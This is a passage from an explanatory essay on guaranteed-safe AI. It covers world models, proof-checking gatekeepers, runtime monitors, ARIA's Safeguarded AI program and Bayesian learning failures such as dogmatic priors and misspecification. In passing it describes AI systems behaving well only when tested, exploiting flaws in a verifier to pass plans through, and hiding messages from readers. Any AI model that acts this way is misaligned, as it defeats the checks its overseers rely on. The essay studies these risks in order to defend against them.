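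Designers can also discount the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and at each step the model has a probability of at most ε of going wrong. Then

probability that the specification holds in the real world ≥ (1 − ε)^n

A proof that covers 1,000 steps gives at least 99.9% confidence if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the model, not from the proof.

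If ε is one in a thousand per step, confidence is still 99% after ten steps. This is one reason to certify a system for a short period and then require it to pass verification again or shut down. But a hundred such periods cover 1,000 steps, so the total risk is no lower unless someone finds and corrects the model's errors along the way. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradicted the model, a simpler backup controller would take over and bring the system to a safe state.

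### Assumptions that others can attack

The best argument for making the world model explicit is that other people can then criticize it. Testing also relies on assumptions about the world, but they don't appear in the test results.

If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, though a vehicle with exactly that rate would have about a 37% chance of a clean record. The inference also assumes that future traffic will resemble the traffic in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them. Someone who reads only the mileage record may never think of this. To build a world model, engineers have to write down how other drivers might behave, and a regulator can object to what they wrote before the vehicle goes on sale.

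In other safety-critical industries, developers already have to state every premise behind their risk estimates, and regulators can reject any of them. With guaranteed safe AI, outsiders could also challenge the specification, including how much risk it accepts.

Tests can also miss unsafe behavior in AI systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. An AI system might recognize that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. A world model can be wrong, but inspecting it doesn't change it.

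Dalrymple and colleagues answer critics who think the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world. They add that if nobody can build a model good enough to show that a system meets a specification, presumably no other method can ensure that it does. This claim goes too far if it means that safety evidence always requires a model of how things work. Doctors knew a good deal about the safety of aspirin long before anyone knew its mechanism. But they relied on new patients being similar to earlier ones, and that kind of assumption is less dependable for an AI system that keeps encountering new situations.

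### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool used by about a million developers. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds says of the framework that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on threat modeling: listing what could go wrong and asking directly why each failure would or wouldn't happen.

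This objection is especially serious when an AI system searches for plans that will pass verification. Suppose the world model wrongly clears one plan in 10,000. An auditor who tries 100 random plans has a 99% chance of finding no error. An AI system that generates 100,000 plans will have about ten that were wrongly cleared. If ignoring a hazard makes a plan look more profitable, the system will tend to choose one of those ten. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the same effect in specifications, where a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a system optimizes against it.

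Andrew Dickson, another critic, bases his argument on what the world models would have to contain. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's onboard software would run as designed. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

Dickson thinks biology and human behavior are much harder still to model. Predicting exactly how a new virus will affect someone would take a simulation of a whole body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered just 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. To prove that a chatbot never misinforms anyone, a developer would have to know who might read its answers and how they would interpret them. Measuring the starting state of a brain or body in enough detail would also be hard. Even a correct proof about a machine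 would not show that the physical machine matches its design, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors. Dickson also doubts that AI will help with modeling before it is so advanced that the help comes too late.

### Ammann's reply

Nora Ammann, a coauthor of the framework, answered both critics with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). She agrees that the guarantees concern a model and that the model will never be a perfect copy of the world. But she argues that the model only has to be sound, meaning that every claim in it is true, and that it can leave a great deal out. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. It also doesn't need complete data about the starting state, since a range may be enough, as with the tank's gauge.

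Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot could still beat most people. But Ammann notes that nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's error. The example therefore shows that a simple model can be useful, which is easier to achieve than soundness.

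Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. To prove that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and ask whether any pair would let the virus in. This would replace a simulation of the body's trillions of cells with a long list of much smaller problems, but one wrong answer could invalidate the guarantee. The test would reject some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann says it is beyond current abilities. A DNA sequence can also do harm without producing an infectious virus, for instance by coding for a toxin.

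Steve Omohundro, another coauthor, describes a proof that would avoid most of the biology. In an earlier paper, he and the physicist Max Tegmark had called for DNA synthesis machines with safety proofs, and Hatfield-Dodds had said this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology." In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro explains that a biosafety board, not the machine, would decide which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make any others. This is far easier to prove, though researchers would need the board's approval for every new sequence. The critics had some reason to expect a more ambitious plan, since *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI system that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a set limit.

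Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the internal numbers of a large neural network are far too complicated for formal verification. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, and neither proposes to verify those numbers. In their design, a gatekeeper stands between the AI system and the world. The AI system must submit a proof with each plan, and the gatekeeper lets the plan through only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it was hard.

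Omohundro adds that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit its weaknesses. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that people can get them for the systems that worry them most. His better argument is that engineers can choose what they build. Chip designers, for example, follow design rules that keep a chip within conditions where simple models work, so they don't have to model every detail of its physics.

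Ammann limits her claims to fields that scientists understand well and that don't depend on chaotic processes or on what particular individuals do. She thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, but doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots. She responds to Dickson's worry about timing by saying that she expects narrow AI tools to help experts draft models and find counterexamples well before superintelligence arrives. Human experts would still audit the models so that an untrustworthy AI system couldn't insert an error unnoticed. She suggests using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to match a proof to a particular machine.

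She also thinks guarantees over short periods can be useful. An advanced controller can run a system as long as a conservative backup could still return it to a safe state. The verifier then has to check only a couple of steps ahead, and the backup takes over if those steps might make a safe return impossible. This works for processes that have a safe state to return to, provided the model accurately represents what the backup can do.

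### What Hatfield-Dodds still disputes

In a short response to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to narrow, well-understood fields to argue that guarantees are feasible, but to the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that they are important. He also doubts that anyone can build models that are both sound and informative.

The tank shows why this is difficult. To allow for a corroded regulator, an engineer could widen the model's range of possible pressure increases from 1–3 bar to 1–5 bar. The new model is sound but useless, because the worst case is now 11 bar and the verifier can never certify opening the valve at the current pressure. The engineer could inspect the regulator and return to the narrower range, but the guarantee would then depend on the inspection. Ammann's approach needs a range wide enough to include the actual increase and narrow enough to permit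 useful actions, and only evidence about the particular system can show whether such a range exists.

Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That criticism doesn't apply to a guarantee with stated conditions, because a monitor can check whether those conditions still hold. The monitor must detect a violation early enough for people to prevent harm. A pressure gauge can give warning while a tank fills, but a monitor that detects a pathogen only when people fall ill is too late.

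Another commenter asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, since Ammann aims the approach partly at AI systems capable of manipulating people. As one answer, her post suggests requiring a proof that a solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which leaves it almost no room for hidden messages. Most useful tasks have many acceptable solutions, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice among them can carry. This would reduce the risk without requiring a full model of the reader, but someone would still have to decide how much information is safe.

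### Checking a model or testing a system

Both sides agree that a proof about a model isn't a proof about the world, that large neural networks are too complicated to verify directly, and that formal methods should be used alongside testing. They disagree about whether people can check a safety-relevant world model more easily than they can test the AI system's behavior.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason to expect that engineers can build an explicit world model. A model of an environment may be simpler than an AI system that acts skillfully in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Engineers could also reuse one model for many AI systems, whereas they have to repeat tests for each new system. But chess players know the rules because people invented them, and nobody has a complete set of rules for how a cell or a conversation works.

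The approach therefore has its best prospects where people have designed most of the environment. Take a firewall that protects messages between parts of a power grid. A message of 1,500 bytes can have 2^12,000 different contents, so no amount of testing will cover them all, but a proof can show that the firewall never forwards a message without valid authentication. The assumptions are that the hardware works as documented, that attackers can't break the encryption, and that they have no other way in. Specialists can examine each of these. (Verified software has still had bugs, which a later section covers.)

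Testing suits a chatbot that gives personal advice better than proof does. Whether the advice does harm depends on the user's health, finances, family and later decisions, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Testers can run thousands of conversations and follow up with real users. Their results won't guarantee safety, but a proof would need a model of the users' lives that nobody knows how to write or check.

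### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The program grew out of Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), which proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. It began in mid-2024 and aimed to use advanced AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. By April 2025, its applications area included nine research teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

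The plan changed as AI improved. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the agency stopped selecting a team for an £18 million award to develop specialized AI for the program. Each new general-purpose model had exceeded his expectations, and he thought many of the capabilities he needed would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools for modeling and verification. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

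ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program had hoped to show that a gatekeeper would be much less risky than offering powerful AI through a general-purpose chat service. That hope depended partly on developers not making high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had proved it wrong. ARIA turned to cybersecurity but allowed the physical-systems projects it had already funded to finish.

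Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical advisor. Her revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient. Ammann also comes close to Hatfield-Dodds's point about where the difficulty ends up, writing that as AI systems take over more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions." The program therefore funds tools that help people audit both by looking for hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

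ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The funding rules in its *Safeguarded AI* call put the case for explicit assumptions into practice. Teams must state their assumptions and the attacks they are defending against, and a separate red team then tries to break each verified system by finding assumptions that fail.

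In August 2026, ARIA reorganized its research portfolio and moved the program from Mathematics for Safe AI into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The earlier area's full remit continues, and active funding did not change.

As part of the program, a team led by the startup HASH has studied pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for AI. It is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. This groundwork is useful, but it hasn't yet shown that a guarantee about a model holds up in the physical world, as Hatfield-Dodds asked. The cybersecurity projects won't fully show this either, because they mostly concern software, where the critics already accept that proofs can work. As the tools mature, Ammann plans to extend them to areas such as energy,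 transport and medical devices, and is considering another round of funding for applications in 2027, the year the program is due to end.

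## Whether evidence corrects a bad prior

An explicit world model stays wrong until someone corrects it, but a Bayesian agent revises its beliefs with every observation. If evidence reliably corrected bad priors, a coherence guarantee would come much closer to a behavior guarantee. A designer could give the agent a broad list of hypotheses and plenty of data, and not worry much about where its probabilities started. Statisticians have proved several theorems along these lines. They offer a good deal to an agent that only watches, provided that the truth is among its hypotheses, and much less to an agent that acts. (The next section covers agents whose hypotheses leave out the truth.)

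### When the data swamp the prior

Take the valve agent that thought only 1% of plants were dangerous when the true figure was 30%. Suppose it holds this opinion about as firmly as if it had already seen 100 plants, one of them dangerous. An auditor then tells it the true condition of each plant it visits. After n plants, r of them dangerous, its probability that the next one is dangerous is

(1 + r) ÷ (100 + n)

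After 20 plants, the agent's estimate of the chance that a plant is dangerous has probably passed 1/21. Above that level, the agent keeps the valve shut even if the report is clean. After 1,000 plants, 300 of them dangerous, the estimate is about 27%, and the original 1% has little effect on it.

Joseph Doob proved a very general theorem of this kind in 1948, and *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) starts from it. Doob's theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that each hypothesis implies a different distribution. The second assumption rules out cases like that of the harm recorder, where two theories predicted the same data. Under these assumptions, the agent can be certain, by its own prior, that its posterior will concentrate more and more tightly around the truth. Statisticians call a prior consistent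 at a hypothesis if this happens whenever that hypothesis is true.

Doob's theorem places almost no conditions on the prior, so it allows priors that evidence can never correct. Someone who starts out certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time satisfies the theorem, but will never learn that the coin is fair. In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a particular truth. The prior must give positive probability to hypotheses close to that truth, meaning that evidence against them builds up very slowly when the data come from the true distribution. There must also be a statistical test that separates the truth from more distant hypotheses, with error rates that shrink toward zero as the data grow. The distant hypotheses then lose probability much faster than the close ones. For a coin or a die, it is enough that the prior gives positive probability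 to every range around the true chances, however small.

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result about two agents who see the same data but start from different priors. If the agents agree about which events have probability zero, each can be certain that their forecasts of the whole future will converge. A similar argument applies to an agent and the true process. If the agent gives the true hypothesis any positive prior, then every event it assigns probability zero also has a true probability of zero, so its forecasts converge to the true probabilities, even when the observations aren't independent.

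When the true hypothesis predicts every observation with certainty, we can limit how many mistakes the agent makes, where a mistake means giving the actual observation a probability of 1/2 or less. The product of the probabilities the agent gave to each observation just before it arrived is the probability it originally gave to the whole sequence, which can't be lower than its prior for the true hypothesis. Each mistake at least halves this product. If the true hypothesis had a prior of 2^−20, the agent can therefore make at most 20 mistakes, however long it watches. A prior that small was a greater problem for the cautious guardrail, which had to account for a great many improbable theories because of it.

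The bound does not limit when the mistakes happen or how much they matter. Twenty bad forecasts are a minor problem for a meteorologist, but if the forecasts are about whether a plant is dangerous, they could lead to 20 accidents.

### Certain by its own prior

Doob's conclusion holds "almost surely," meaning with probability one, but that probability is the agent's own. As Zaffora Blando explains in *Pride and Probability*, a Bayesian agent is essentially certain, before it sees any data, that it will reach the truth, yet "there is no objective or external guarantee" that it will.

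The statistician Philip Dawid showed how odd this certainty can be. Suppose that each day a forecaster announces a temperature that it thinks the next day's high has an even chance of exceeding. Over 100 days, the high exceeds that figure 80 times. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each day was like an independent toss of a fair coin, so the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. An onlooker would conclude that the forecasts run too low. But the forecaster's figure for day 101 already takes the first 100 days into account, so it still thinks the high has an even chance of exceeding that figure.

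Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves a general version. It considers any rule that selects days using only information available beforehand, such as all days with a forecast close to 30%. If the rule keeps selecting days forever, a coherent forecaster assigns probability one to their average forecast on those days matching how often the events occur. Dawid found this hard to accept, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it. A forecaster who corrects for a bad record is sensible but incoherent. Dawid had considered it unlikely but possible that a coherent prior could include monitoring of the forecaster's own record. Oakes's *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) ruled this out.

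Joseph Kadane replied to Dawid in the same journal, accepting the theorem but denying that it was a problem. A coherent forecaster has already decided how to respond to every possible run of data, so it has no reason to respond differently when one occurs.

Dawid points out a practical answer to his worry. People use a statistical forecasting system only as long as it seems to work, and they can repair or replace it when its forecasts go wrong. An AI developer can do the same, but the check has to come from outside the agent's own reasoning, and the agent must be willing to let someone replace its model.

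Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this self-confidence counts against Bayesianism. Suppose an agent sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether the whole sequence is periodic. The agent is open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, further digits could still raise its probability of "periodic" to at least one half or lower it below one half. An adversary can show an open-minded agent digits that raise the probability, then digits that lower it, and so on forever. Belot proves that the sequences that keep such an agent changing its mind forever are typical, in a topological sense that doesn't depend on anyone's prior, even though the agent assigns probability zero to encountering one.

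Some of those who replied to Belot deny that topology is a good guide to probability. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, note that someone who believes a coin is fair is certain that heads will come up half the time in the long run, though the sequences with that property form a topologically small set. A ban on being certain of topologically small sets would therefore forbid people to believe that a coin is fair. But they think Belot needs only the weaker claim that it should be permissible to doubt one's own eventual success. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, shows that an agent can have such doubts if it gives up countable additivity, the rule for adding up the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities. Zaffora Blando keeps the usual rules and finds several classes of questions for which success is typical both topologically and probabilistically.

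These replies make Bayesian agents look less arrogant, but they don't make any particular agent more likely to reach the truth. That still depends on how well its prior fits the world.

### When there are infinitely many outcomes

For coins and dice, enough evidence will correct any prior that spreads some probability everywhere. David Freedman showed in 1963 that this can fail for processes with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as one that can produce any whole number. He constructed a prior that gave positive probability to every neighborhood of the truth, but whose posterior settled on a different hypothesis.

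A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a process produces 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. One of the agent's hypotheses, the rival, wrongly gives 1 a probability of 1/4 and makes each later number three-quarters as likely as the one before. The others are near-copies of the truth. Copy k has almost exactly the right probabilities for the numbers up to k, but gives zero probability to anything larger. The truth isn't among the hypotheses, but the copies get arbitrarily close to it as k increases.

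Each draw multiplies the odds of a surviving copy against the rival by about 4/3 on average, or roughly 10^125 over 1,000 draws. But by then the largest number drawn is probably around 10, and every copy below that number has been eliminated. If the prior for copy k is 10^(−4^k), the surviving copies started with probabilities too small for a factor of 10^125 to make up for. More draws raise the odds of the copies that survive but also eliminate more copies, and the agent becomes certain of the rival.

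Schwartz's first condition excludes this prior. A copy that rules out a number that can occur isn't close to the truth in her sense, because a single draw can refute it. The example also fails the strict form of realizability. This failure is common when hypotheses form a continuum, like the possible biases of a coin. An agent whose hypotheses are computer programs avoids it, because the agent can list them all and give each one a positive prior.

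Diaconis and Freedman showed that a prior a statistician had recommended can also fail, in answer to Bayesians who said nobody would use a prior like Freedman's. The problem is to estimate a quantity from repeated measurements when the distribution of the measurement errors is also unknown. If that distribution is symmetric with one main peak and two smaller ones, the Bayesian estimate can swing forever between a value that is too high and one that is too low, even though the ordinary average of the measurements would converge to the right answer. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, Diaconis and Freedman (1998) later studied a regression problem and found that priors with a bell-curve shape always led to the truth, but flat priors usually didn't.

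Diaconis and Freedman concluded that in problems with very many unknowns, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have." But many of these problems do have good priors. Freedman showed that when the outcomes are whole numbers, any prior has a consistent one arbitrarily close to it. Diaconis and Freedman also suggest a check that a developer could run before deploying a system, though it covers only the truths that somebody thinks to invent: invent a truth, generate imaginary data from it, and see whether the posterior converges on that truth.

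### What an agent never tries

So far, the evidence has not depended on what the agent believed. But an agent that acts gets evidence about the actions it takes, and it chooses those actions based on its prior.

Suppose the valves of a new design are either all sound or all faulty. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that they are faulty, and the only way to find out is to open one. Opening a sound valve is worth +1, opening a faulty one is worth −100, and the agent will have 40 opportunities. If it opens the first valve and continues only if nothing goes wrong, its expected utility is

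0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2

so it never opens any. If the design is in fact sound, the agent gave the truth a prior of 70% and will still never learn it. The calculation already includes the value of the information. With 43 opportunities instead of 40, the first test would be worth the risk.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much a bad prior can affect AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate. Each has a positive prior, and environments with shorter programs have higher priors. Ray Solomonoff introduced this type of prior, called a universal prior, in the 1960s for predicting sequences. No real computer can run AIXI, but it is a useful theoretical standard because it considers such a broad range of hypotheses.

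Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a course of action is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior as follows:

1. Choose any policy π that a computer could carry out, a universal prior to start from, and a small number ε.
2. Define a false environment. While the agent follows π, this environment produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that the original prior predicts. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
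3. Build a new prior that mixes the false environment and the original prior in the ratio 1 to ε. The false environment's share is 1/(1 + ε). Every environment that had a positive prior before still has one.
4. Let the agent follow π. Both parts of the mixture give each observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes their shares.
5. Consider a departure. It is worth 0 in the false environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

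The agent therefore follows π for as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.1, the posterior of the false environment stays at 0.909 forever, and departing from π is worth at most 0.091. Suppose π ignores a plant's alarms and earns 0.2, while answering them would earn 0.9. An agent that expects 0.2 from ignoring the alarms will never answer one, because it expects at most 0.091 from answering. It therefore never sees the evidence that would correct it, since a single answered alarm that earned any reward would refute the false environment.

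This is consistent with the convergence theorems. The true environment had a positive prior all along, and the agent learns to predict what happens when it ignores alarms. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth, but its beliefs about the policies it doesn't follow may not.

The construction works for any policy a computer can carry out, including very bad ones. In one example, the agent earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third digit right. An agent with the matching dogmatic prior scores 1/3, while random guessing would score 1/2. The problem can affect any Bayesian agent whose environment responds to its actions, if its prior is bad enough, with two exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward predicts well, because expected later losses don't affect its choices. Bayesian agents also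 learn to act optimally in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, if they give enough weight to the distant future.

Avoiding dominated strategies doesn't help either, because no policy is dominated when the possible environments include every computable one. For any two different policies, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent follows the first policy where they diverge, and 0 forever if it doesn't. The second policy does worse there, so it can't dominate the first. Wald's theorem could rule out two of the valve agent's four policies because the list of possible plants was short.

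Evidence can correct a bad prior more easily in a predictor that never acts, unless the predictor serves as a guardrail. When a guardrail blocks an action, its estimate of the harm goes untested, so an overestimate can persist as it does for the dogmatic agent. An underestimate is more likely to meet contrary evidence because the guardrail allows the action, but that evidence may be a harmful accident.

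### The price of exploration

A single departure would correct the dogmatic agent's prior, so one remedy is to make the agent experiment, most simply by forcing it to try random actions occasionally. Suppose one of a plant's ten controls destroys the plant, and the agent picks a control at random on 1% of its steps. The chance of destruction is 0.1% per step, or 63% over 1,000 steps.

Exploring less and less over time doesn't solve this. If the expected number of random trials is finite, the agent eventually stops exploring and may never discover something important. If it is infinite, the agent will eventually try every control, including the one that destroys the plant.

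Tor Lattimore's BayesExp is a more careful method that explores only when the agent expects to learn something. Its average performance converges to the best possible from wherever the agent finds itself, whichever universal prior it starts with. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They also doubt that the guarantee is the right one, because an agent in an inescapable trap, where every action gives no reward, meets it perfectly when nothing better is available.

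Thompson sampling adds randomness in a different way. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic agent has a 1 in 11 chance on each draw of picking something other than the false environment. If answering alarms is best under most of the alternatives, it will answer one after about 11 draws on average. Leike, Lattimore and others proved in 2016 that Thompson sampling becomes optimal in the long run in very general environments, in a sense that an agent caught in a trap can also satisfy. However, the agent tests well-founded beliefs about disaster as readily as unfounded ones. If departing from π does bring disaster, and the agent is right to be 91% sure of it, it will still depart after about 11 draws on average.

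An optimistic agent acts on the most favorable hypothesis that the evidence hasn't ruled out. It would ignore the false environment from the beginning, because more favorable ones remain possible. Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved that such agents also learn to act optimally under certain conditions. But an optimistic agent does the opposite of the cautious guardrail. When deciding what to do with a valve, it would treat every plant that passed inspection as safe, and in the example of a thousand plants it would cause all 60 accidents.

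People could choose the experiments instead. An operator might make the dogmatic agent answer an alarm in a test plant, where little can go wrong, and the reward would refute the agent's false hypothesis about its environment. This is probably the best of these remedies for a real system. But it can't refute a hypothesis that predicts punishment only outside the test plant, or only for actions too dangerous to test. The operators also have to know which experiments are safe, so their beliefs must supply some of the knowledge that the agent's prior was supposed to supply.

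### Choosing a universal prior

The other remedy is to start with a better prior. Dogmatic priors look contrived, but favoring simple hypotheses doesn't necessarily rule them out, because the simplicity of hypotheses depends on the language used to describe them. A universal prior measures an environment's complexity by the length of its shortest program on some reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. A designer could invent a language in which "punish every departure from π" is a very short program.

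The choice of universal machine matters little for prediction in the long run. A program written for one machine will run on another if it comes with a translator, and the translator has a fixed length. If the translator is 100 bits long, switching machines raises the limit on the number of mistakes by about 100. Leike and Hutter show that no similar result holds for the agent AIXI, because a bad choice of machine can determine what it does for the whole period over which it counts rewards.

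They consider requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one, but this wouldn't exclude the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine can run the standard machine's programs by adding only 4 bits to each. In the other direction, the translator mainly has to describe the standard machine, π and ε, so it is also short if π is simple. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid an arbitrary choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution.

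In practice, an ordinary programming language might give a good enough prior. A program that punishes departures from π has to specify π, and if this takes 40 extra bits, the program's prior probability falls by a factor of about a trillion. Programs of similar length would reward those departures, so many of the predicted punishments and rewards should roughly cancel. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. This argument is reasonable, but nobody has defined "natural" precisely enough to turn it into a theorem.

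A real system would also have to approximate the universal prior, which no computer can calculate exactly. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives a probability of zero to some sequence that a computer could generate. In one such sequence, each digit is the opposite of the one the prior predicts. Two approximations may give zero probability to different sequences. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem then doesn't apply, and the two may never converge even if they are given the same data.

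Even with an ideal choice of language, some decisions would still depend on the prior. Suppose two theories agree about everything anyone has observed, but one implies that an untried action is harmless and the other that it would destroy the plant. Past evidence can't favor either theory, and the only way to test them is to take the action. Whether the agent should do so depends on the stakes and on its prior probabilities.

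## What happens when the truth lies outside the agent's hypotheses

If none of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses is true, more evidence can't lead it to the truth, although it may still become very confident.

The valve agent with no hypothesis of danger is an extreme case. If a plant fails inspection, which this agent considers impossible, Bayes' rule requires it to divide zero by zero, so it can't update. Misspecification is usually harder to notice, because the agent's hypotheses allow for everything it sees but are all somewhat wrong. A robot with a mistaken model of how people choose has this problem.

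### The nearest hypothesis

Statisticians have known since the 1960s roughly where such an agent ends up. The answer depends on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis Q predicts data that really come from P:

divergence of Q from P = sum over all observations x of P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

The divergence is zero if Q gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that if observations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, then under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth.

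This happens because each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. After n observations, the odds of hypothesis A against hypothesis B are roughly

prior odds × exp(n × (divergence of B − divergence of A))

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the example of an agent that thinks a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. Suppose the true figure is 60%. The divergence from the true distribution is 0.38 for the 20% hypothesis and 0.10 for the 80% hypothesis. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the odds in favor of 80% have grown by a factor of 2^40, about a trillion. The agent is now practically certain of a figure that is 20 points too high.

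If the coin is fair, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, and the agent never settles on either. After 10,000 tosses, it has about a 93% chance of favoring one of them by more than a million to one. Which one it favors depends on chance and will keep changing as the tosses continue. Berk gave an example of this kind of failure to converge.

There may be no nearest hypothesis if the world doesn't follow one fixed distribution. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the infra-Bayesianism framework, describes a coin that lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on. An agent that assumes independent tosses with an unknown bias predicts each toss from the share of heads so far. At the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but the next run is twice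 as long and lands entirely on the other side.

If the hypothesis class is very rich, the posterior needs further conditions to concentrate near the hypotheses closest to the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that it does so if the class isn't too complex and the prior gives enough probability to hypotheses near the closest ones. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) has two examples where it isn't enough for the prior to give probability to hypotheses near the closest one.

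### Close in prediction, wrong in decision

The formula for divergence contains no utilities, so the hypothesis closest to the truth by that measure can still be badly wrong about the event that matters most.

Suppose a factory has 100 machines. Each day, with probability 0.01, a shared fault such as a power cut makes all of them fail. On other days, none fails. An agent assumes that the machines fail independently at some unknown rate and learns the rate from experience. The hypothesis nearest the truth is a rate of 0.01, which is correct for each machine. When setting a repair budget, the agent will correctly expect an average of one failure per day.

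But the agent thinks the probability that all 100 machines fail on the same day is 0.01^100, or 10^−200, when the true probability is 0.01. Suppose a backup system costs $100 a day and prevents a loss of $1 million whenever all the machines fail. The backup saves $10,000 a day on average, but the agent values it at far less than a cent and doesn't buy it.

More data only makes the agent more certain. After 1,000 days, it has seen about ten days on which every machine failed, and it treats each as 100 independent failures on the same day. Its posterior for the failure rate has a standard deviation of about 0.0003. Because the machines all fail together, the agent has only 1,000 independent observations rather than 100,000, so the standard deviation should be ten times larger.

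If the agent had given a shared fault even a one-in-a-trillion prior, a single total failure would have multiplied the odds of that hypothesis by about 10^198, making the agent nearly certain of it. The agent can't make this correction because its hypothesis class doesn't include a shared fault.

Anyone who looked at the records would quickly notice the problem, because the agent expects at least one failure on 63% of days and failures occur on only 1%. A later section covers methods for detecting such mismatches. A rarer fault would be harder to catch. Suppose the machines usually do fail independently, and the shared fault occurs about once in ten years. The data would then fit the agent's hypotheses very well until the day of the fault. The backup would still be worth buying, since it would save about $270 a day on average.

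*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) describes a similar problem with the bell curve. If an agent's hypotheses are all bell curves, it will learn the right average and the right spread, whatever the true distribution is. It will then give a result at least six standard deviations from the average a probability of about two in a billion. Some distributions with the same average and spread give such a result a probability of 1/36, which is 14 million times higher. Owhadi and colleagues admit that this comparison is extreme, since even a moderate amount of data would show that those distributions aren't bell curves. But a distribution can look like a bell curve in the middle and have much fatter tails, and it may take a lot of data to tell the difference.

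### When updating is too fast

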